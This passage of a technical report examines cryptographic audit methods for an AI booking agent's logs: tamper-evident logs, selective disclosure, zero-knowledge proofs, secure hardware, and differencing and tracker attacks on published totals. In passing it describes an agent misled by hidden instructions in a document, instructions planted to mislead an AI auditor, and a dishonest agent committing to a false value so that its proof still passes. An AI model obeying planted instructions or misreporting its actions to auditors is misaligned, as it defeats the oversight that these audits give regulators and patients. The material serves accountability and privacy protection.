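The calculation works in only one direction, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive those three event keys without being able to work out the epoch key or any other event's key. They then decrypt the three payloads, check that each matches the hash in its event record, and follow the inclusion proofs to the published roots.

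The recorder hashes the payload before encryption, and Bindschaedler and colleagues mention no salt. Anyone with the event record could therefore guess a payload that has few possible values, even without a key. This needs fixing before a clinic could use the system safely. Adding a random value to each payload before hashing would prevent such guessing with almost no overhead.

### What the tests found

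The researchers generated artificial workloads of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls, including file operations, database queries and requests to other agents. They ran each workload 30 times on one Apple computer, adding one layer of protection at a time. At 10,000 calls, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch. Replaying 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent showed a similar pattern. These delays hardly matter for an agent that waits far longer for a database or a language model.

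To test for tampering, they attacked a 10,000-event log at ten positions and counted how often the verifier noticed:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Merkle tree added | Anchored roots added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. There were no false alarms. Testing ten positions per attack confirms that the prototype works as the mathematics predicts, but provides little evidence of how well the recorder would resist a skilled insider.

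The researchers also staged three incidents and searched the logs for evidence. In one, hidden instructions in a document misled the agent. A text search of the plain log returned 79 events for safety checks and 13 for delegated actions, with only one relevant event in each set. Searching the structured fields returned only the relevant event both times. This improvement came from the eight fields rather than the cryptography, so an operator could get it without hashing. The fields are inside the encrypted payloads, so a regulator that has only the event records can't run these searches itself.

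Anchoring is cheap on a secondary network that settles its transactions on the main Ethereum blockchain in batches. From 100 transactions on a test network, the researchers estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost $2.30 on the secondary network, compared with $6,885 on the main blockchain. At those prices, the clinic's 12 epochs would cost about 3 cents on the secondary network or $83 on the main one. Fees vary, and the researchers did not test the system against alternatives that avoid a blockchain.

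They accept that a timestamping service or a shared transparency log may be simpler if the parties agree on one beforehand. That seems the better choice for a clinic group and its regulator. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording agents' permissions and actions, proposes having an accredited EU provider timestamp the roots, which would give them a legal presumption of integrity. A blockchain makes more sense when an agent breaks into a stranger's system, since the operator and the data holder won't have agreed on a service or log.

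Bindschaedler and colleagues list six limits. Actions that bypass the recorder aren't logged. The recorder also doesn't capture messages that agents exchange by other routes or what happens inside the model. Entries written after an attacker takes over the machine can't be trusted. If the payloads are lost, the root proves only that a log existed. Anchoring stops when the blockchain is unavailable, and an operator can also delay it on purpose. Even without an outage or deliberate delay, if the clinic's 1,200 actions were spread evenly over eight hours, each epoch would stay open for 40 minutes, during which the group could rewrite it.

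### What keys and event records give away

Anyone who obtains an epoch key, by theft or legal order, can compute the keys to all 100 events in that epoch. Anyone with the master secret can open the entire log. The researchers say their scheme gives selective disclosure only when the audit is cooperative.

Shorter epochs reduce the damage from a leaked epoch key. With ten events per epoch, a leaked key would expose ten payloads, and anchoring the clinic's log on the cheaper network would still cost less than 30 cents. Alternatively, the group could draw an independent random key for every event, which would leave no epoch key to steal. The 1,200 keys of 32 bytes would take up only 38 KB, but a thief who copied the whole key store could still read everything.

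Event records expose some information even if no key leaks, because tool names and times stay readable. A tool called `cancel_hiv_followup` would reveal what happened without the payload, and an exact time would again let someone match the text on Helen Price's phone to her record. The group should give its tools neutral names, and it could round the time in the event record and keep the exact time in the payload.

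### Letting the regulator choose

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is genuine, but not that it is representative. The clinic group could open 37 entries that support its account and leave ten damaging ones closed, and every proof would still be valid. The regulator should therefore choose which payloads to open. It should first receive all 1,200 event records, which show how many entries there are and which tools the agent used.

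Crosby and Wallach show how to prove that a list of entries is complete. The logging software flags certain entries, such as every attempted change, as it writes them. Each point in the tree also carries a flag if anything below it does, and the hashes cover the flags. When the regulator asks for all the attempted changes, the group returns the 44 flagged entries and, for each remaining branch, a hash marked as unflagged. The regulator can then verify, without seeing the other 1,156 entries, that no flagged entry was left out.

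This works only if the software flagged the entries correctly. The regulator can test that by opening some of the other 1,156 at random. Suppose that ten of them are really changes that lack a flag. The first draw misses all ten with probability 1,146/1,156, the second with probability 1,145/1,155, and so on. In general, if h of N entries are hidden changes and the regulator opens n, its chance of finding at least one is

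```
1 - C(N-h, n) / C(N, n)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For N = 1,156 this gives:

| Hidden changes | 50 entries opened | 100 opened | 300 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 9% | 26% |
| 10 | 36% | 60% | 95% |
| 30 | 74% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is good at exposing widespread problems but poor at finding a single bad entry. A regulator that suspects a particular change should look for it in the database's own log.

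The regulator has to draw the sample after it has the root. If the group knew beforehand which entries would be chosen, it could hide changes in the others. An entry that the group can't open should also count as a failure, or at least as unresolved, because otherwise the group could avoid opening an entry by claiming to have lost its key. The sample can't reveal emails or other actions that never reached the log.

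Opening 300 entries exposes patient data from about a quarter of the unflagged log, and most of it has nothing to do with the fault. The regulator mainly needs to know whether each sampled entry changed anything, which it could learn without seeing the patient's name.

### Opening part of an entry

When an entry is signed or hashed as a single block, the group has to open all of it or none. Redactable signatures avoid this by letting somebody remove chosen parts of a signed document without invalidating the signature on the rest. A simple version treats each field as a leaf of a small Merkle tree and signs the root. Some versions also hide that anything is missing, which would be a drawback here because a regulator needs to know where the gaps are.

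SD-JWT, the format that Fett and colleagues define, does something similar with a list of hashes. For each field that may need hiding, the signer hashes a fresh salt together with the field's name and value, and puts only the hash in the signed document. To open a field, the group sends its salt, name and value. The regulator hashes them and looks for the result in the signed list. For the cancellation, with shortened, invented hashes:

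```
signed entry 0417
  tool:    update_booking
  hashes:  04bd...  7f3a...  c19e...  e852...

opened for the regulator
  [salt, "new value", "cancelled"]  gives  c19e...
  [salt, "urgency",   "urgent"]     gives  04bd...
```

The other two hashes hide the patient and the clinic. The regulator doesn't learn the names of those fields either, though it can see that there are two. If only some entries have a "test result" field, the number of hashes could reveal which ones do, so the standard recommends adding decoy hashes that correspond to no field.

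With this format, the regulator could open 300 entries and see only the type of action each one records. It could also pass an entry to another agency with fewer fields open, and that agency could still verify the signature. But anyone who stole the opened fields could prove they were authentic, which would make a leak more damaging.

Two recipients can also recognise the same signed entry by its hashes, even if the group opened different fields for each. This undoes the benefit of giving a health inspectorate and a data protection authority different codes for Helen Price. Fett and colleagues suggest issuing several copies of the entry, each with new salts. The group would have to make these copies when it writes the log and include them all in the tree.

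SD-JWT was designed for credentials such as identity documents, where one organisation signs the data and somebody else chooses what to show. At the clinic group, the same organisation might do both, so the signature would prove only that the group stands by the entry. The regulator would still need a root from before the dispute. The Flight Recorder stores events in a compact format called CBOR. *Selective Disclosure CBOR Web Tokens (SD-CWT)* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard equivalent to SD-JWT for this format. The standard was still a draft in June.

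### Deleting an entry by destroying its key

Deleting an old entry normally breaks a hash chain, but data protection law requires organisations to erase personal data they no longer need. A common solution is to destroy the encryption key and keep the hash. In *aiAuthZ*, the software clears the encrypted contents when the retention period ends, marks the rows as redacted and adds a record of the deletion to the chain. The hashes still match because they never covered the encrypted contents directly.

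In the Flight Recorder, destroying one event's key doesn't erase the event while the epoch key exists, because anyone with the epoch key can recompute the event's key. Likewise, anyone with the master secret can recompute a destroyed epoch key. To erase one patient's events, the group would have to encrypt everything it wants to keep under new keys and then destroy the old secret. If each event had an independent random key, the group could instead destroy only that patient's keys and any backups of them.

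It is uncertain whether this counts as erasure. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), which the board finalised in July, treat encrypted data and salted hashes as personal data. The board accepts that deleting the key should make encrypted data unintelligible, and that deleting the salt should make a hash impossible to link to its source, provided that nobody copied the key or salt and nobody breaks the algorithm. It warns that even the best encryption will eventually become outdated if the data is kept indefinitely. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the board for not explaining further when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies the GDPR.

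The board looks more favourably on commitments that are "perfectly hiding", meaning that even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the content. It considers such a commitment useless once the original data and the random value used to make it are gone. Ordinary salted hashes don't meet that standard, though with long salts the practical difference is small today.

An unsalted hash is a much bigger problem, because someone could use it to guess the contents of Helen Price's payload even after the group destroyed the key. The time and tool name also remain readable. The group should salt every payload from the start, keep the salt inside the payload so that destroying the key makes both unreadable, and delete event records once it no longer needs them to verify the log. It should not destroy keys or delete records while an investigation is open, because the regulator may still ask to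 open the entry and the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims.

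## Proving facts about the log without showing it

Often the regulator only wants to know whether a particular fact about the log is true. A zero-knowledge proof can establish this without revealing any entries.

### How a proof can hide its evidence

The prover, here the clinic group, holds hidden data. The verifier, here the regulator, has only a public statement about that data, such as "no entry in the log with this root records a read or write on the payroll table". The prover computes a proof, and the verifier runs a program that accepts or rejects it. An honest prover can always get a true statement accepted, and a dishonest prover has practically no chance of getting a false one accepted. The verifier learns only that the statement is true.

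*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives a small example in which a prover shows that it knows a secret number, 7, without revealing it. All results are remainders after division by 23, so the public number is 13, the remainder of 2^7 = 128.

1. The prover picks a random number, 3, and sends 2^3 = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 5.
3. The prover computes 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 5. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.)
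4. The verifier checks that 2^5 equals 8 × 13^5. Both leave a remainder of 9.

The random 3 masks the secret in the prover's answer. Someone who didn't know the secret could write an equally convincing record of this exchange by choosing the challenge and the answer first, then working out the opening message. The record therefore can't reveal the secret. But in a live exchange the prover has to send the opening message before it sees the challenge, so a cheat would have to guess the challenge. That works one time in 11 here because there are 11 possible challenges, while real systems have around 10^77.

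Most systems replace the verifier's challenge with a hash of the earlier messages, so the prover can send one file that anyone can check later. Software first translates a statement about the log into a long list of additions and multiplications, and the prover then shows that the hidden entries satisfy all of them.

### Three statements about the clinic's log

Each of these proofs relies on a commitment that the regulator already holds, such as the root of the tree over all 1,200 entries.

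| Public statement | What the group must commit to beforehand | What the proof leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the records of exactly 412 distinct people. | Every entry, with the patient number for each record read | Who they are, which clinics they attend, and whether the log is missing any reads |
| No entry touched the payroll table. | Every entry, with the table's name in a fixed field | Whether the agent found salary data somewhere else |
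| By noon on Monday, all 37 changed records had their old values again. | The night's log with the old values, and the bookings table as it stood at noon on Monday | Whether anyone missed care in the meantime |

To prove the first statement, the group's software sorts the 480 hidden patient numbers and proves that the sorted list contains the same numbers as the log. Sorting puts repeats next to each other, and the value changes 411 times, so the list contains 412 different patient numbers. A patient who registered twice would count twice. The total also depends on what the group counts as a read, since the records of 1,046 people reached the booking tool. Counting distinct values is an ordinary database query, and *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) cites two systems, ZKSQL and vSQL, that prove the answers to such queries.

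The payroll proof has to cover all 1,200 entries, since one exception would make the statement false. If table names are readable in the log, the regulator can check them directly and doesn't need a proof. Even when the names are hidden, the proof doesn't rule out that the agent read salaries somewhere other than the payroll table. If the agent read them in a spreadsheet attached to an email, the log entry would show only the email tool.

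The group couldn't have proved on Friday that all 37 records had their old values, because six changes were still in force. The statement could stay false even after staff had dealt with those six. If Helen Price agreed to a new appointment on 14 May, for example, her booking no longer has its old value, although she is content. The regulator could allow for agreed new times, but only if the booking system records the patient's agreement in a fixed field.

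### A fast proof and the source-record gap

Gopalakrishna measured the cost of simple proofs between AI agents. In the test case, a trading agent has an order from a retail client for $7.35 million, and a risk agent must check that the order is no more than $10 million. The trading agent sends a commitment to the amount and a proof, but not the amount. The commitment is

```
C = vG + rH
```

where v is the amount, r is a random number that hides it, and G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can subtract one such commitment from another without opening either. The risk agent can therefore compute a commitment to the difference between the limit and v. The trading agent then proves that both v and this difference lie between 0 and 2^32 - 1, counted in cents. If the order were over the limit, the difference would be negative, which in this arithmetic becomes an enormous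 number outside the range. A clinic group could use the same method to prove that an incident affected fewer than 500 people, the HIPAA threshold for prompt notice to HHS, without giving the number.

A 608-byte range proof for a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check on one virtual processor. Combining sixteen 64-bit proofs into one reduced their total size from 10,752 bytes to 928. The system rejected altered proofs, proofs reused for a different order, and 2,000 attempted forgeries.

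A governance team has to sign each rule, because a compromised agent could otherwise register a limit so high that any order would pass. For the same reason, a regulator should write the statement to be proved rather than accept the operator's wording. The regulator should also keep the full proof. Gopalakrishna's audit log stores only a hash of each proof, but *Search-Bound Proximity Proofs* (2026) notes that an auditor needs the proof itself to re-verify it independently. In that design, the proof is about 724 bytes.

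A valid proof shows that the committed amount is within the limit, but not that it is the amount in the client's order. A dishonest agent could commit to one dollar and prove that it is within the limit. Gopalakrishna considers this gap between the proof and the source record, rather than speed, the approach's main limitation. The clinic's log has the same gap. If the database returned 500 people's records and the agent's software logged only 412, the proof of "exactly 412" would still be valid.

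Gopalakrishna's preferred remedy is to run the proving software next to the database and have the database sign the commitment, so that the agent never handles the value. Alternatively, the database can give the agent the value with a signature. Gopalakrishna also designed a version that runs the proving software in secure hardware and binds the hardware's certificate to the proof, so that neither works if the other is replaced. The test used a mock certificate authority rather than real hardware. The certificate shows only which program ran, not what data it received, so the program needs its own encrypted connection to the database.

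These remedies depend on the honesty of whoever controls the database. That is reasonable when an outside agent has broken into a hospital's system, because the hospital has little reason to protect the agent's operator. But the clinic group controls both the agent and the database, so it could falsify the source before the data is signed.

### Proving which model produced a result

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) applies proofs to a regulatory audit and finds a similar gap. In its use case, a financial institution must show an auditor that its credit risk scores come from an approved model, without revealing the model. The institution commits to the model and a set of approved inputs, then proves that the committed model produced a given score from one of those inputs.

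For a small credit model with about 7,800 parameters, the proof took 0.74 seconds to make and 0.15 seconds to check. Running the model without a proof took about 7 microseconds, so proving was roughly 100,000 times slower. Proofs for an image model with 3.5 million parameters took about 7.8 seconds.

The institution could still commit to the approved model and use a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore say proofs shift trust rather than eliminate it, and the auditor needs separate evidence of which model the institution runs in production.

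Proving that a language model produced a given output is much harder. Gopalakrishna cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters, and an agent may run its model hundreds of times in a night. Such a proof would show that the model produced the call that cancelled Helen Price's appointment, but not why.

### Letting people find reads of their own data

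None of these proofs would tell Helen Price whether the agent had read her record. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) presents VAMS, a system that would let her find out. An organisation that wants data, such as a police force seeking communications data or a research group seeking medical records, writes a request to a shared log that nobody can edit. The data provider answers only logged requests. People can find the requests about themselves, an auditor reviews all requests, and the public can check the auditor's statistics.

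The threat model covers requesters who submit invalid requests, auditors who publish false statistics and people who try to find their neighbours' entries. A log server might show people different versions of the log, but they could expose this by comparing what they received. The main threat the model excludes is collusion between requesters and data providers, who could exchange data without logging it.

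This excludes the clinic group, which is both requester and provider, and the Medicare break-in, because an intruding agent submits no request. VAMS would suit an agent that works with another organisation's data by agreement, such as an insurer's agent that queries hospital records.

Each log entry has a label that only the right people can recognise:

```
label = Encrypt(key:  requester's number for the person,
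                text: provider's number for the person || n)
```

Here n changes predictably with each request, for example by counting up from 1. A patient who knows both numbers computes the labels for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and looks each one up until one is missing. The labels look random to other people, so they can't tell whether two entries concern the same patient. Only the patient and the auditor can decrypt the request itself. If the identifying numbers are short, an outsider can guess them, as with hashed patient numbers. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend computing the key with a deliberately slow function, and suggest that organisations could issue long random identifiers.

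### Statistics that the public can check

The auditor can't publish the original records to support its statistics, so VAMS uses a method called MultiBallot, adapted from a voting scheme. The auditor splits each record into an odd number of shares. With three shares, each answer is correct in two of them and false in one. Suppose the agent changed a patient's record at a clinic other than the sexual health clinic:

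| | Record changed? | Sexual health clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| True record | Yes | No |
| Share A | Yes | No |
| Share B | No | No |
| Share C | Yes | Yes |

The auditor publishes everyone's shares, with tags that let patients find and check their own. The clinic's 412 people would have 1,236 shares. Each of the 35 people with a changed record contributes two "yes" shares to the first column, and each of the other 377 contributes one, for a total of 447. Any reader can subtract 412 from that total to find that 35 people had a changed record.

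The method can only estimate how often answers occur together. Hicks and colleagues measured errors below 2% for pairs of answers that occurred together in about 11% of a million records. With three shares and two questions, the typical error works out at about √(2N) for N people. That is about 1,400 for a million people, which fits their measurements. For 412 people it is about 29, so the method couldn't show that three people had a changed record at the sexual health clinic.

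The shares also limit how much detail a record can contain. In a dataset of 1,000 people, someone who knows one of a person's three shares has less than a 0.01% chance of reconstructing the record if it has no more than ten fields. If they know two shares, the limit is four fields.

VAMS is fast enough for most such uses. A prototype built on Trillian, a system for tamper-evident logs, took 35 milliseconds to add a request and 14 to retrieve one, and handled up to 102 requests a second. A prototype built on the blockchain platform Hyperledger Fabric took 65 milliseconds to add a request and 66 to retrieve one, and handled 40 requests a second. British authorities make about 750,000 requests for communications data a year, or roughly one every nine seconds during working hours.

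### Secret court orders and joint totals

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses a case where even the affected people can't be told. American judges often seal the orders that let investigators obtain a user's data from a technology company, and forbid the company to tell the user. In the paper's design, the judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request and a proof that the request matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. When the seal expires, the court can open its commitment.

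Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. With their system, the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof without an order that a judge had committed to. But if an agency and a company collude and post nothing, the ledger shows nothing wrong. The researchers accept that technology can't force a log to match real events, and they leave this case to the judge who later sees the evidence in court.

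Each proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking one took at most about a third of a second. An agency could hide which judge approved a request by proving that the request matched one of up to 1,000 orders, without revealing which one.

The courts also publish totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google, without showing one another their figures. This uses secret sharing. Suppose a judge has issued 7 orders and all sums keep only the last two digits. The judge picks 61 and 88 at random and adds 58, since 61 + 88 + 58 = 207, which ends in 07. Three servers receive one number each, and none of them learns anything from its number alone. Each server adds up the numbers it has received from all the judges, and the three sums together give the total. (A real system would keep many more digits.)

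The design uses 12 servers, one for each regional appeals court it includes, and the figures stay secret as long as one server is honest. In a simulation, adding up figures from 1,000 judges took the servers less than 20 seconds. With 300 judges all taking part directly, it took almost eight minutes. Counting how many judges exceeded a threshold was much slower, taking tens of minutes for about 250 judges.

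Hospitals that use the same faulty booking agent could report a joint total this way. That would be useful for public statistics, but a regulator would normally also need to know which hospital had the problem.

Hicks and colleagues criticise the design by Frankle and colleagues as too specific to one setting and less transparent than VAMS. They also object that its proofs need a trusted setup, in which several institutions jointly create the keys and then destroy the random values they used. Anyone who kept all those values could prove false statements. Gopalakrishna's proofs need no such setup. VAMS seems the simpler choice when an auditor may read every request. Proofs are more useful when the public has to check that the rules were followed without relying on such an auditor.

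### Finding the people on two lists

Suppose that 60 people have complained to the regulator about missed appointments. It wants to know which of them are among the 35 whose records the agent changed, without telling the clinic group who complained. Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One version works like this:

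1. Both sides convert each person's name and birth date into a number h, using the same public method.
2. The regulator raises its numbers to a secret power a and sends the results, h^a. The group raises these to its own secret power b and returns them in the same order.
3. The group sends its own numbers as h^b, in random order, and the regulator raises them to the power a.
4. The regulator compares the lists. Since (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a, the same person gives the same result on both.

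The calculation uses remainders of very large numbers, so neither side can reverse it to find the other's secret. The regulator learns which complainants are on the group's list and how many people the list contains. The group learns only that the regulator has 60 names.

The method assumes both sides compile their lists honestly. The regulator could add people it was just curious about, and the group could leave patients out. Both sides should therefore commit to their lists first, though this doesn't show that the lists are right. Spelling also matters, since "Helen Price" and "Helen Pryce" give unrelated numbers.

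Frankle and colleagues cite proposals to use private set intersection in surveillance, including for searches across large databases. The method gives little protection when one list covers almost everyone. When Top Health Doctors gave Services Australia the details of about 5,500 customers, the agency could in principle have used private set intersection instead. But nearly every Australian resident is in Medicare, so most of the 5,500 would have matched and the agency would still have learned their names.

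### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read. The processor signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the program. A regulator could write a program that reads the whole log and outputs only the number 412, and the clinic group could run it on such a processor. The regulator would check the certificate, and the group would know that only the number had left the machine.

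Using secure hardware takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. In tests that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, image models took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long to run with secure hardware as without it. But both sides have to trust the manufacturer, because the certificate depends on its keys. A flaw in the chip could reveal the log or allow a false answer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing or power use.

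Secure hardware can also handle questions that are hard to express as arithmetic. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside such hardware, reads private files and answers questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A clinic's regulator might ask whether any booking note contained instructions aimed at the agent, a condition that would be very hard to define for a zero-knowledge proof.

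Rowstron tested the design on the program code for 21 published papers. When he paired code with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system correctly answered every time that the code neither implemented the paper nor produced its results. When the code was paired with the right paper, a coding assistant with full access to the code disagreed with 11 of the system's 105 answers. In one case, the system judged the code complete, but the assistant found that the source files were empty outlines. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes.

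The prototype only emulated secure hardware. It also sent material to an outside language model, so a clinic using it that way would expose patient data to another company. The organisation under audit can plant instructions in its files to mislead the auditor. The signed record would preserve evidence of this, but the regulator might still receive a wrong answer.

Limiting the number of questions and the possible answers to each protects program code better than it protects patients. Forty questions with four possible answers each reveal at most 80 bits, which is too few to copy a 256-bit key. But identifying one patient among 200,000 takes fewer than 18 bits.

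### When a proof is worth the trouble

Gopalakrishna's figure of 6.2 milliseconds is for one number. A proof about the clinic's whole log has to show that each of the 1,200 entries belongs to the committed tree, which requires computing many hashes inside the proof. At a few seconds per entry, roughly what Frankle and colleagues needed for their simplest proofs, this would take more than an hour. Newer software is faster, and some hash functions suit such proofs better than SHA-256, but the group would have to choose one when it writes the log. An hour is acceptable for a serious incident. It may be harder to find someone at the regulator who can check that the program tests the statement in the report. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) still consider it an open question what can be proved about agents' audit trails and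 with how much overhead.

The regulator also has to specify the exact statement before the group can prove it. The regulator can specify new statements after the incident if the committed entries contain the necessary fields, but with the proofs that Frankle and colleagues use, each new kind of statement needs a new setup.

Proofs are a poor way to start an investigation, because officials often don't yet know which entries matter. If the group fails to prove a statement, the regulator can't tell whether the statement is false, the data is missing or the software is broken. A regulator with the power to see the log will usually do better to open entries with the patients' details hidden, and use proofs for totals that it would otherwise have to take on trust. Proofs make more sense for a recipient with no right to the data, such as a foreign agency or a company whose system the agent entered.

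Even a perfect proof reveals that its statement is true, which can be enough to expose someone. A proof that the only booking the agent cancelled for 9.20 on 12 May was at the sexual health clinic would identify Helen Price to her acquaintances just as the log entry would. Statements that are harmless separately can also identify a person when combined. The regulator can reduce the risk by asking for less precise statements, such as that fewer than ten of the changed records were at the sexual health clinic, instead of exactly three.

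## How repeated questions and revised reports identify people

A regulator that sees only totals can still learn about individual patients, sometimes by accident. Suppose it suspects that the booking agent misreads two-digit birth years, such as reading "28" as 2028 instead of 1928. It asks the clinic group how many people's records the agent changed, then asks for the same total without patients born before 1930. The answers are 35 and 34, so the regulator learns that the agent changed the records of exactly one patient born before 1930.

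The agent therefore changed the record of exactly one person born before 1930. If the group's only patient that old is the fictional Edith Moss, the two totals identify her. The group has already reported that four of the 35 people had bookings at its memory clinic. If someone asks for that number again without patients born before 1930 and the answer is three, they learn that she had a booking there.

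This is a differencing attack, in which someone learns about one person by comparing two answers that differ only in whether they include that person. A group of 200,000 patients probably includes many born before 1930, but the same subtraction works with any description that fits only one person, such as a birth date and a postcode.

The regulator meant no harm here and had the legal power to demand Edith Moss's name. But its staff may wrongly assume that totals are harmless, and publish them or send them to another agency with less care than they would take with names.

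### Refusing small counts

The obvious defence is to refuse any question whose answer covers only a few people. With a minimum of ten, the group would withhold the memory clinic's totals of four and three but still give the totals of 35 and 34.

A questioner can recover even the totals that the database refuses to give, as database researchers showed in the 1970s. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) gave a general method. It assumed that the database also refuses questions about very large groups, since otherwise a questioner could ask about everyone, then about everyone except one person, and subtract. If the data covers n people and the minimum group size is k, the database answers only questions that cover between k and n - k people.

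Their example is a database of 12 university employees that gives totals only for groups of at least two people. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database does not give a total salary for female computer science professors. But it gives the total for all five women, $90,000, and the total for the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

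That attack needs a new pair of questions for each target. A general tracker works for everyone in the database. It is any description T that fits between 2k and n - 2k people. To count the people who fit a forbidden description C, the questioner asks two permitted questions and subtracts:

```
count(C) = count(C or T) + count(C or not T) - n
```

In the clinic example, n is 412, the number of people whose records the agent read, and k is ten. Suppose 230 of them are women and 182 are men, so "women" can serve as T. C is "born before 1930, with a changed booking at the memory clinic".

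| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many are women, or fit C? | 230 |
| How many are men, or fit C? | 183 |
| Total | 413 |

The two answers count everyone once except Edith Moss, who counts in the first as a woman and in the second because she fits C. They add up to 413, one more than the number of people, 412, so exactly one person fits C. If nobody did, the second answer would be 182 instead of 183.

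Raising the minimum count doesn't prevent tracker attacks until the minimum is so high that the answers are useless. General trackers can exist for minimums up to a quarter of n, which is 103 here, and a method that uses two trackers raises this limit to a third of n, or 137. A group that refused all counts below 138 couldn't report that the agent had changed 35 people's records. Trackers are also easy to find. With a minimum of ten, the data must contain a tracker if it divides people into at least 21 distinguishable classes, such as 21 different birth years.

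### Publishing only fixed tables

Denning later pointed out that in all these attacks, the questioner controls what each question covers. The group could take away that control by releasing only a few tables that it chooses itself. This is safer, but a reader can still identify people by combining the tables.

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) illustrates this with a county that has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The statistics office publishes only totals that cover at least two businesses. The employee numbers below are invented.

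| Published total | Businesses covered | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| North Bend | Its brewery and its bottler | 17 |
| South Bend | Its brewery and its bottler | 16 |
| Brewing | Both breweries | 21 |
| Bottling | Both bottlers | 12 |
| Publicly owned | North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler | 19 |

Adding the brewing and publicly owned totals gives 40, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend business once. Subtracting South Bend's total of 16 leaves 24, so North Bend's brewery has 12 employees. The other three numbers follow from the totals. Without the fifth total, many sets of numbers would have fitted.

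In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) searched for individual records that would produce exactly the totals in 34 of the 180 sets of tables that the Census Bureau had published. For one census block in Yankton, South Dakota, three tables were enough to reconstruct a resident's record. The first showed that the block had a single resident, who was white, the second that this resident was a man aged 25 to 29, and the third that he was not Hispanic. For larger blocks, software solved the equations relating the records to the published totals.

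The researchers proved that only one set of records, with most adult ages grouped into bands, fitted the published tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could run the same test and so would know which rebuilt records were exact. These records have no names, but someone who already knows a resident's name, address, sex and age could look up that person's race and ethnicity. For 3.4 million people in these blocks who were easy to single out and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, an attacker would have inferred their actual census answers on race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

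### How much harm the census result shows

Statisticians have argued about this work since the Bureau released its first results. In those results, the Bureau gave a much larger estimate, that an attacker could correctly re-identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) explains that this was a worst case in which the attacker already had the names and addresses from the Bureau's own confidential file.

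Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, each assigning different identities to the records. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, questioned how many of the matches were due to chance. Ruggles argues that a count of matches means little unless compared with random guessing. For instance, guessing "white" is usually right in a block where nearly everyone is white.

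The 2023 paper answers a good part of this. Its proof that only one solution exists answers Muralidhar's objection for 97 million people, but not for the other 212 million. It also rules out the easiest kind of guess by looking at people who differ from the majority in their block, since guessing the majority's answer would be wrong for all of them. The critics still seem right that 179 million overstates what an attacker would gain. The stronger evidence covers only 3.4 million people, about 1% of the population, and many of their neighbours already knew the facts it reveals. But in a clinic's records, the people who differ from those around them may be the three whose sexual health bookings were changed, which their neighbours probably don't know.

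In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to their statistics. They must instead use broader categories or rounding, or withhold numbers as a last resort. A department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in its statistics, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Census Bureau, said that people can often reverse-engineer the remaining methods, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The order doesn't cover incident reports, but a regulator that copied it would rely on the kind of protection that fails in the brewery example.

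### Rebuilding a database from approximate answers

The clinic group could make its answers slightly wrong on purpose. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how wrong they would have to be. Their model database holds one secret yes-or-no value for each of n people, such as whether the agent changed that person's record. The questioner picks any set of people and asks how many of them have a "yes". The answer may be off by up to E:

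```
d_i = 1 if the agent changed person i's record, otherwise 0
a_q = (sum of d_i over everyone in the set q) + e_q
      where the error e_q is between -E and E
```

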